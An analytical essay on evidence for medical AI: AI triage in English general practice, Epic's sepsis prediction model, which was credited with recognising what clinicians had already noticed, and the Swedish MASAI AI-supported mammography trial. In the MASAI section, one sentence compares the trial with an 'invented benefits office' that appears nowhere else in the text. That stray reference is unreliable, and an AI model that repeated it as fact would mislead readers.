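- *AI triage*: software judges how urgent the request is or where the patient should go. It may only flag urgent requests for staff, or it may let the patient book an appointment before anyone at the practice has read the request.

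*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) charts NHS England data on the growth of online requests. Practices received about 2.7 million in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025, the peak month. These totals include requests made through plain forms, so they don't measure the growth of AI triage. In most current digital triage, a person still decides what to do, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026).

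Both arrangements shift work to patients, who have to explain the problem without anyone prompting them, but they don't have to wait on hold. The practice can also see people in order of need rather than in the order they called, which is an improvement if it judges need well.

### The Groves Medical Centre

The best-known results for AI triage come from the Groves Medical Centre, a practice in New Malden, on the edge of London. In October 2023 it introduced Rapid Health's Smart Triage, which asks patients questions, assesses their symptoms and lets them book a suitable appointment. The consultancy Unity Insights evaluated the system up to February 2024 with NHS funding, and *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) reports the findings.

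| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a pre-bookable appointment | 11 days | 3 days |
| Patients booked into same-day appointments | 62% | 19% |
| Requests made by phone | 88% | 18% |
| Length of a GP appointment | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |

The system allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement. The practice achieved these results over the winter, its busiest time, without hiring anyone.

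The wait of 11 days applied only to people with pre-bookable appointments, who were a minority before the change and a large majority after it. If same-day appointments count as no wait and everyone else had a pre-bookable one, the average wait fell from about 4.2 days to 2.4. That fall of about 42% is still a substantial improvement, but it is smaller than the reported 73%.

The fall in same-day bookings is harder to interpret. For every 100 patients, 43 fewer got a same-day appointment. Many of them may have been better off, because someone with a sore knee might take a same-day slot only to avoid an 11-day wait, and would prefer a convenient time later in the week. But same-day bookings would also fall if the software failed to recognise urgent cases. Published summaries of the evaluation give no figure for missed urgent cases. To estimate how many there were, GPs could read a random sample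 of the requests the system had booked for a later day, and the practice could check how many of those patients had gone to hospital before their appointment.

The summaries also give no figure for patients who started the questions and gave up. Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* gives an average triage time of three and a half minutes at practices that use Smart Triage. Even if that average covers only patients who finished the questions, it is a small burden compared with a morning of redialling.

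Griffiths also reports that 70% fewer patients needed a repeat appointment, because they had received the right care on their first visit. Longer appointments may have contributed to this drop, but the number would also fall if patients gave up on the practice or went to a hospital instead.

The practice delivered 8% more consultations a day, while GP appointments became 50% longer. If both figures applied to the same appointments, GPs would have been spending 62% more time with patients, with no extra staff. Automation may have freed some of that time, but the consultation count probably also includes appointments with nurses and other clinicians.

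Later publicity described the results more broadly. Healthcare Management, citing data from practices that use the system, says the wait for an appointment fell from 11 days to 3 "on average". The figures match the Groves result, but the article doesn't say that they cover only pre-bookable appointments, and a reader could easily take them for an average across many practices. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* reports that more than 200 practices and local networks of practices, with about three million patients, now use Smart Triage.

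### Similar gains from a plain form

The Groves replaced a phone system with an online form and AI triage at the same time, so we can't tell from its results how much the AI contributed. A practice in Oxfordshire reports similar gains from a plain form that GPs read themselves. McManners (2025), in *Online consultation is a 'game-changer' for general practice*, writes that the practice's waits for routine appointments were heading beyond two weeks in 2021, but fell to about five days after the change and stayed there.

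Patients describe the problem on the form in their own words and often add photos. The form includes questions about warning signs and an instruction to call instead if the problem is urgent. A GP then decides who should see the patient and how soon. GPs settle roughly a third of clinical requests by texting the patient or sending them to another member of staff or service. Like the Groves, the practice has moved to 15-minute appointments.

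Patients can still phone or walk in, and receptionists ask them the same questions that are on the form. In the 2025 national GP survey, 92% of the practice's patients rated it as good overall and 97% rated contacting it as good.

McManners is a GP describing a change his own team made, and the wave of demand at the time might have eased anyway. But the improvement has lasted for years, and the survey is independent of the practice. This evidence suggests that much of the gain at the Groves could have come from sorting requests by need, whether software or a doctor did it. If so, the main advantage of AI triage would be that it saves the doctor's time.

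### Patients who cannot use the form, and the work it creates

Other practices have had more trouble. For *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, Turner, Morris and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 patients and 18 staff before the pandemic. The abstract gives the number of practices as eight, but the table lists seven. Only one of those seven used a tool with algorithm-based triage, so the findings are mostly about plain forms.

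The forms made access easier for some people, including deaf patients, carers and those who couldn't leave home. Others found the questions laborious or didn't know how to describe their problem because they couldn't tell who would read the form. One woman said her 92-year-old mother had no way of reaching a GP online.

Practices found ways round this, but these created extra work. One practice fitted in older patients who turned up without an appointment, but didn't advertise this. At another, receptionists filled in the form for patients, and one receptionist said she cringed at having to ask such personal questions. Some staff also felt more isolated and less satisfied with their work. Two of the seven practices in the table had abandoned their tools.

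Every patient in the study was White British and had used an online tool, so the only evidence about people whom the forms excluded entirely comes from relatives and staff. The interviews show what problems can occur, but not how common they are.

Later research found similar problems. Payne, Dakin and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice*, followed 12 practices in England, Scotland and Wales for 28 months. Patients and staff often praised the convenience of combining remote and in-person care, but systems meant to save time also created new inefficiencies, and access became less equal. The practices also had staff shortages and tight budgets, so the online forms were not the only cause of these problems.

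Offering another route helps only if the practice lets people use it. At a second practice where Watkins worked, patients who had dyslexia, lacked internet access or needed an interpreter were exempt from the form, but staff repeatedly asked some of them to fill it in anyway. The form also included irrelevant questions, such as whether a toddler smoked.

People who phone may also wait longer than those who use the online form. *Choreographing Triage*, a study based on observing practices at work, describes concerns about slow access for patients who didn't use the form. At the Groves, 18% of requests still came by phone, and the published summaries don't compare waiting times for phone and online requests. A practice could easily make that comparison from its own records, but it would be harder to find people who had stopped asking for help.

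### Data from about 6,000 practices

amcunningham72, in *Digital Triage in General Practice*, used public NHS data, mostly from February 2026, to compare about 6,000 English practices. The analysis divides them into thirds by the number of online requests they receive for each registered patient. The data don't separate plain forms from AI triage, so the results concern online requests in general.

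| | Lowest third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the day's calls that arrive from 8 to 10am* | 35% | 25% |
| Calls answered from 8 to 10am* | 52% | 58% |
| Answered calls and online requests, 8 to 10am*† | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Answered calls and online requests, whole day*† | 20.7 | 25.5 |
| Appointments† | 23 | 25 |
| Patients reporting a good overall experience | 80% | 74% |
| Diabetes patients meeting all three treatment targets | 46.2% | 45.1% |

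*From about 4,300 practices with phone data. †Per 1,000 registered patients per working day.

Patients at practices with many online requests had an easier time on the phone, but staff had a busier morning. A phone line limits how many patients can get through at once, while any number can submit a form at 8am.

The measure of demand counts only requests that reached the practice. At practices that rely on the phone, nearly half of early callers got no answer, and they are not counted unless they get through later or write in. Some of the extra demand recorded at practices that receive many forms may come from people who would have given up on the phone elsewhere. The form is an improvement for those patients, even if it makes the practice look more overloaded.

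Staff also do much of the added work without recording it as an appointment. According to the data pages by amcunningham that accompany the analysis, the highest third of practices handled about 240 more online requests per 1,000 patients each month than the lowest third, but recorded only 55 more appointments. A doctor who reads a request and replies with advice may do useful work that is not counted as an appointment. If the NHS judged productivity by appointments alone, practices with many online requests would look less productive than they are.

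Clinical results differed little between the groups. Practices with many online requests did slightly worse on diabetes treatment targets, perhaps because urgent requests left less time for routine care. In the most deprived fifth of areas, practices with many online requests found 50.4% of cancers through urgent referrals, compared with 48.5% at practices with few. Being able to send a form outside working hours may help people who can't spend the morning on the phone. Online requests may therefore make it easier for some people in poor areas to get help while excluding others.

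### Why comparisons between practices can mislead

Patients are less satisfied at practices with many online requests, but the forms may not be the cause. Practices choose how much to use them, and the ones with the worst phone queues have the most reason to switch. Suppose that introducing a form raises the share of satisfied patients at an overstretched practice from 68% to 74%, while a well-staffed practice nearby keeps its phone system and stays at 80%. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the form lowered satisfaction by six points.

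The bias could also favour the forms. If well-organised practices adopted them first, a comparison would make the forms look better than they are. As amcunningham72 points out, this may be one reason for the higher cancer detection in deprived areas.

After adjusting for practice size and deprivation, the analysis attributes 4.9 points of the 6.5-point gap in satisfaction to the rate of online requests. But it has no measure of how well each practice was managed, or of how overstretched it was before it introduced the form.

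The dates of the data don't match either. Patients answered the satisfaction survey in early 2025, about 11 months before the month used to count online requests. Online requests were growing quickly, so some practices in the highest third may have received far fewer when their patients answered the survey.

The finding about demand has better support. amcunningham72 cites ESTEEM, a randomised trial published in 2014, in which practices that added phone triage had 33% more patient contacts than practices that gave usual care. The triage appeared safe and cost about the same, but it didn't reduce the overall workload. Phone triage differs from an online form, but both add a step before the appointment.

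### The Manchester trial of AI triage

Researchers have rarely tested AI triage on real patients in general practice. Alamoudi and colleagues tabulate 22 studies from an earlier review. Nineteen used real patient data from hospitals, while the other three covered primary care and used written cases or interviews.

A trial led from the University of Manchester should provide better evidence. It tests an optional AI feature of PATCHS, an online form. The feature flags urgent and emergency requests for staff and tells patients what to do next. The plan registered in ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024) was to randomly assign at least 40 practices. Half would get the AI feature immediately, and the rest would keep using PATCHS without it for a year. Because both groups use the same form, the comparison can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of replacing phone calls with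 forms, which the Groves evaluation couldn't do.

The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that practices complete late. The researchers consulted patients and practice staff, who chose this outcome. It is more closely tied to patients' safety than the number of phone calls is. The researchers also planned to examine the AI's accuracy and whether it works equally well for people from different backgrounds.

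The main outcome can still miss some failures. Practice staff decide which requests were urgent, so if they and the AI both overlook a dangerous symptom, the request won't count as delayed. Patients who can't use the form aren't in the data. Practices in the comparison group could also ask for the AI feature during the trial, which would make any effect look smaller.

The people running the trial have links to the product. Its lead, Ben Brown, is a medical director at OneAdvanced, which sells PATCHS (Healthcare Today, *Making AI work for GPs and patients*, 2026). The team has reduced the risk of bias by publishing its analysis plan and by keeping the university researchers unaware of which practices had the AI until they finish the analysis.

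The trial was due to end in April 2026. Neither the trial registry nor the project's web page, THIS Institute's *Using AI to help prioritise urgent GP care requests*, gives any results, so it is still unknown whether the AI feature gets urgent patients seen sooner.

### Triage in the NHS App

NHS England is expanding AI triage without waiting for those results. In July 2026 it announced that a tool in the NHS App would reach more than 200,000 people within a year and all users by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service, such as a GP, pharmacy or emergency department, or passes the information to a clinician. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in other ways, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*.

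NHS England based its case for the AI triage tool on a trial at a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, where 29% fewer people queued on the phone and satisfaction held steady. A doctor at the practice says the tool has given staff more time to use their judgement. But Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reports that NHS England hasn't published how many patients used the tool, whether requests simply moved online or whether the practice had less work overall. In the national data, practices with many online requests also had a smaller morning rush on the phone, but they had more requests in total.

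Uptake may be limited too. Pulse cites a Health Foundation survey in which 49% of respondents said they would be willing to use the tool. If the rest keep phoning, the practice will need enough staff on the phones, and the average wait for all patients could fall while the wait for those who phone gets longer.

Shaw and colleagues are evaluating AI triage in the NHS, including the plans for the app, and expect to finish by the end of January 2027. They intend to interview patients and staff and to examine who benefits from the change and who bears the burden.

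## The Epic sepsis model and predictions made after doctors had acted

Unlike AI triage in general practice, which can judge a request before anyone at the practice has read it, early-warning software in hospitals usually reads a medical record that doctors and nurses are already adding to. Its predictions can therefore reflect their suspicions as well as the patient's symptoms, and evaluators may credit the software with what staff had already worked out. This seems to have happened with a sepsis prediction model sold by the US medical-records company Epic Systems.

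### Sepsis and the purpose of a warning

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Antibiotics and fluids work better the sooner they start, but the early symptoms are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that doctors still miss many cases. A warning helps only if doctors act sooner than they would have without it.

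More than half of US hospitals use Epic's records software. In 2018 the company released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

Researchers usually judge such models by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so an AUROC of 0.63 doesn't mean the model is right 63% of the time, though press releases and news reports often describe it that way. It also doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is, so a model with a high AUROC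 can still produce mostly false alarms.

### How doctors' orders can raise the score

An invented case shows how a model can appear to predict sepsis by registering what a doctor has done.

1. At 2:00 a doctor notices that a patient is feverish and confused, and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood.
2. At 2:15 the model reads the new orders. Such orders often came before sepsis in its training data, so the patient's score rises past the alert threshold.
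3. At 2:55 a lab result shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the case now meets the formal criteria for sepsis.
4. An evaluator later finds a high score 40 minutes before the patient met the criteria, and counts it as a successful prediction.

An alert based on what a doctor has already done gives the doctor no new information, but the model can still have a high AUROC. Suppose a model checks only whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture, and doctors have ordered one for 80% of the patients who are about to meet the sepsis criteria and for 10% of everyone else. In a random pair with one patient from each group, the patient about to meet the criteria has the higher score 72% of the time, and the two patients tie 26% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, although the model uses no direct information about anyone's health. Before the doctors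 place their orders, every patient has the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

Epic trained its first model on cases in which sepsis "began" when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan said that it therefore predicted "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". He said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that his team defined sepsis and its onset differently.

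### The Michigan study of 2024

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing mattered. They used the scores that Epic's first model gave during 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 stays. In 85% of those, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can show organs are short of oxygen) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

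| Predictions counted | What can earn a good score | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | Recognising sepsis that has already begun | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | Agreeing with a doctor who has already acted | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | Warning the doctor | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

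The model and the patients were the same in each row, but the time window changed, which changed the task. For most patients, the middle window includes a period when a doctor was already investigating or treating them, so it isn't a fair test of prediction, even though every score in it came before the patient formally had sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues removed that period, the model did no better than guessing.

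The model's use of doctors' orders probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cut-off also leaves a model with less information. To account for this, the researchers built a simple model that used data such as vital signs, age and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. An equal drop would have taken Epic's model to about 0.53, so more than half of its fall might have happened even if it hadn't used doctors' orders.

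The method may also have somewhat understated both models' performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, while the others typically stayed for more than three days and so had longer to reach a high score by chance.

An order is also an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. A lactate test was the first order in almost half of the cases, and a doctor might request one for other reasons. When the researchers counted only orders for antibiotics or fluids as a sign that the doctor had recognised sepsis, the AUROC was 0.55, which is slightly better than guessing but still a weak basis for alerting a doctor.

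### The work that alerts create

Singh and his colleagues had already tested the model in 2021, on 38,455 stays at the same hospital. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

Doctors were already treating most of those cases. The model flagged almost 7,000 hospital stays, and 183 of them involved patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 people for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up. False alarms take time away from other patients and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Staff who see many false alarms may also start to ignore the alerts, which hospitals call *alert fatigue*.

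How good the model looks depends on the denominator used for the 183 patients. They are 7% of all the patients with sepsis, but Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model identified only 7% of those whom clinicians had missed. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics. In total, that leaves roughly 860 patients, flagged or not, who didn't get them in time. The 183 are about a fifth of that group, which is still a low share but three times the reported one.

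### Epic's reply

Epic told TechTarget in 2021 that doctors recognise many septic patients themselves and that the model is meant to find the harder cases, such as those 183. Epic also said the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital and had chosen a threshold that flagged many patients.

The argument about harder cases is good, and it supports judging the model on warnings that come before doctors act. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 67% of sepsis cases. Raising the threshold also couldn't have improved the AUROC, which was 0.63 in that study.

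After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other researchers had found that patients in hospitals using the alerts had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Results like these matter more than an AUROC, because a model that mostly agrees with doctors could still help patients if its alerts led the rest of the hospital to act faster.

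The evidence on deaths is weak. It comes from a study by Cull and colleagues, which used billing codes to identify sepsis patients and compared those treated before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 sepsis patients die. If staff then also record 50 mild cases, of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even if the alerts save nobody.

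A trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, provides better evidence that alerts can speed up treatment. It randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care in which both doctors and pharmacists received the model's alerts. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. An alert might speed up treatment even after a doctor has suspected sepsis, for instance by prompting a pharmacist to prepare the drug. But the benefit may depend on how a hospital uses the alerts, since Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

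### The revised model

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The new definition, Sepsis-3, is an international standard. Epic said Sepsis-3 didn't exist when the company developed the first model, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

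The revised model is much better at warning of sepsis before doctors act. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The revised model's AUROC before sepsis began was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers removed predictions made after doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the revised model's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Singh, a prominent critic of the first model, co-wrote the paper.

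Dutta and colleagues repeated the Michigan test on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system, where staff couldn't see the scores. The revised model's AUROC was 0.89 and didn't fall when they removed predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they removed predictions made after the first lactate order, so the model may still benefit somewhat from doctors' suspicions.

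Its false alarms remain common. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis, about the same as with the original model in 2021. But the original caught only a third of cases, in a group where sepsis was more than twice as common.

### Which patients and predictions count

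The revised model's AUROC still depends heavily on which visits researchers include. About two thirds of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' study were by people whom the emergency department sent home, only 0.3% of whom had sepsis. Including these visits raises the AUROC because a model can fairly easily give a low score to someone with, for example, a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

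Researchers also have to choose whether to evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for 31,951 stays in a Boston-area hospital system. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest score from each stay, or from the last eight hours before sepsis began. It was 0.62 when they tested at each hour whether the score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

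The hourly test is closer to what a nurse experiences, because a false alarm on Monday still interrupts the nurse's work even if the patient develops sepsis on Thursday. Tuttle and colleagues used the model without local training, which may partly explain the low result. In the other two studies, hospitals had trained it on their own patients, and the AUROC for individual predictions was mostly around 0.8.

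After a first alert on a patient, hospitals often mute further ones for some hours to spare staff interruptions, so an early false alarm could silence a later correct alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if there was no blood count yet. This excluded the 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan in which the patient met the sepsis criteria within that hour. The researchers chose a threshold at which the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of early warning, since there was hardly time to warn anyone, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would be overestimating it.

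Finally, both research teams applied Sepsis-3 by using doctors' orders to identify infections. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated doesn't count as a case, so these studies can't show whether the model would have found the people who most needed a warning. Doctors could look for such patients by reviewing the records of people who died or deteriorated without treatment for sepsis.

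Many hospitals haven't switched to the better model. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the revised version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a different sepsis tool. epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026) says that existing tools, by contrast, generally activate only after a clinician has begun to act. That description fits Epic's original model better than the revised one, which at the four health systems typically gave its correct warnings one to seven hours before doctors' first orders.

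### Whether patients do better

An early warning can still fail to help if staff ignore it or would have started treatment in time anyway. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) therefore examined patient outcomes after one health system made the scores of Epic's model visible to clinicians in August 2024. The researchers used data from the previous 14 months to estimate what would have happened without the model. In the four months after the change, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use was 43.5%, compared with an expected 47.0%, which suggests that the alerts didn't lead to overtreatment.

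The study measured deaths among all inpatients, so staff couldn't have lowered the death rate by recording more mild cases of sepsis. But it found a third fewer deaths from all causes, which is too large an improvement to credit confidently to the model. Only about a third of hospital deaths in the US involve sepsis, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to account for the difference.

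The data also include about 195 inpatient stays per day before the change but only 111 per day after it, so the two periods may cover different kinds of patients. Other changes at the hospitals could also have contributed. A trial that randomly assigned patients or wards to the alerts would address both problems. Researchers in Sweden have used random assignment to test how AI in breast screening affects patients' outcomes.

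## AI in Swedish breast screening: a changed task tested on its outcome

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a new way of reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. The new procedure openly gave radiologists less to do. Before the trial began, the researchers decided to judge the procedure mainly by the cancers doctors later diagnosed in women whose mammograms had seemed normal.

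### From two readers to one

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But nearly all the women screened are healthy, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

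MASAI's control group got the standard procedure. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that part of Sweden. They could clear the woman, recall her for further tests or refer the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

In the other group, a commercial AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists switched the marks on after reading the images without them. They were told to recall women whose examinations were in roughly the highest-risk 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

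A radiologist still looked at every mammogram and made the final decision, but about 92% of women in the AI group no longer had a second reader. The change gave the women no extra work, and according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, they would notice no difference.

The hospital's image system randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of the two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. Only 172 women declined to take part. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations in the AI group, so radiologists read those in the standard way. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, whereas the invented benefits office's accuracy figure left out the forms its system couldn't handle.

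Sixteen radiologists, including the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, read the mammograms. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so they knew when they were reading the AI group. A reader who wanted the AI to succeed might have recalled more women from that group, but this would probably have produced more false alarms, and the two groups had almost the same number.

### Why the researchers counted interval cancers

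An *interval cancer* is a breast cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

The number of cancers found at screening doesn't measure how many were missed, because nobody knows about a missed cancer at the time. The number can also rise when screening gets worse. A programme that found ten additional harmless tumours but missed five additional dangerous ones would report five more cancers overall.

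Earlier technologies had this problem. Lång and colleagues cite a study of older computer aids in which detection of *in situ* cancers (abnormal cells that haven't spread into the surrounding tissue) rose by 34%, but detection of invasive cancers didn't increase. Chance could explain the 34% rise. They also mention tomosynthesis, a more elaborate kind of breast X-ray. It finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but when they wrote, researchers hadn't convincingly shown that it reduced interval cancers.

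Interval cancers are diagnosed outside the screening programme, so it can't lower their number by finding more harmless tumours. They also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many cancers screening misses. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that screening had clearly missed 17% of the cancers, while 41% had shown no sign even in hindsight. Screening can also miss a slow-growing cancer that causes no symptoms before the next round and so is never counted as an interval cancer.

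Interval cancers also take years to count. As an early safeguard, the researchers checked the number of cancers found among the first 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The rate was 6.1 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, so they continued.

### How a non-inferiority trial works

A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new treatment is no more than slightly worse than the old one, whereas most trials test whether it is better. This is useful when the new treatment has some other advantage, such as saving radiologists' time. The researchers must say beforehand how much worse they would accept. This limit, called the *margin*, was 20% more interval cancers in MASAI.

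To pass, a trial's whole 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, has to stay within the margin. The observed result alone isn't enough, since a small trial could land within the margin by luck. In MASAI, the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20 times the control group's rate.

The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Whether that increase would be acceptable in exchange for saving nearly half the readings is a value judgement, but the researchers made it before they knew the results.

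### Results

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the workload, the cancers found and the false positives (women recalled who turned out not to have cancer) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers in the final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

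| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | |

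*Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Ratios of cancers and false positives compare rates.*

The upper end of the confidence interval for interval cancers, 1.18, is just below the limit of 1.20, so the new procedure passed. It would have failed if the margin had been 15%.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces them. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly called the decrease nonsignificant, but Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases".

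AI may well reduce interval cancers, but the trial was too small to confirm it. Lång and colleagues cite research in which 20 to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. If that was true in MASAI, catching all of them would have prevented only 19 to 28 of the control group's 93 interval cancers.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or of subtypes with a worse prognosis (43 against 59). These figures are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. One tumour can fall into all three categories, so the figures aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

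The 44% saving in workload is a saving in the number of readings, and the researchers didn't measure hours. Radiologists mostly skipped second readings of mammograms that the AI had rated less suspicious, and these are probably the quickest to read. The saving in time may therefore be smaller than 44%, though it is probably still large.

The trial is strong evidence that the new procedure improved this screening programme. Radiologists found more cancers with far fewer readings and no clear increase in false alarms, and a large rise in interval cancers is unlikely. The trial can't separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas, because the AI did both.

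### Possible overdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis* means finding a cancer that would never have caused the patient any trouble. She may then have surgery or other treatment for nothing.

Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 screening and interval cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra cases. The rest are either cancers that the AI group's radiologists found earlier, which is the purpose of screening, or overdiagnoses.

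The trial's sensitivity figures don't resolve this. Sensitivity is the share of all these diagnosed cancers that radiologists found at screening. It was 80.5% (76.4–84.2) with AI and 73.8% (68.9–78.3) without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Finding a harmless cancer at screening raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one.

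The types of cancer found give some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Each group had only three in situ cancers of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. Radiologists in the AI group also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. The European expert panel concludes that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, so some might have grown too slowly to cause harm.

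Later screening rounds could help settle the question. If AI finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer left to find next time, while overdiagnosis would leave a lasting excess of diagnosed cancers in that group. This comparison works only if the control group continues without AI, since otherwise radiologists would start to find the same harmless cancers there too. That may be difficult because many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) also points out that the trial wasn't designed to measure deaths from breast cancer.

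### Radiologists' skill

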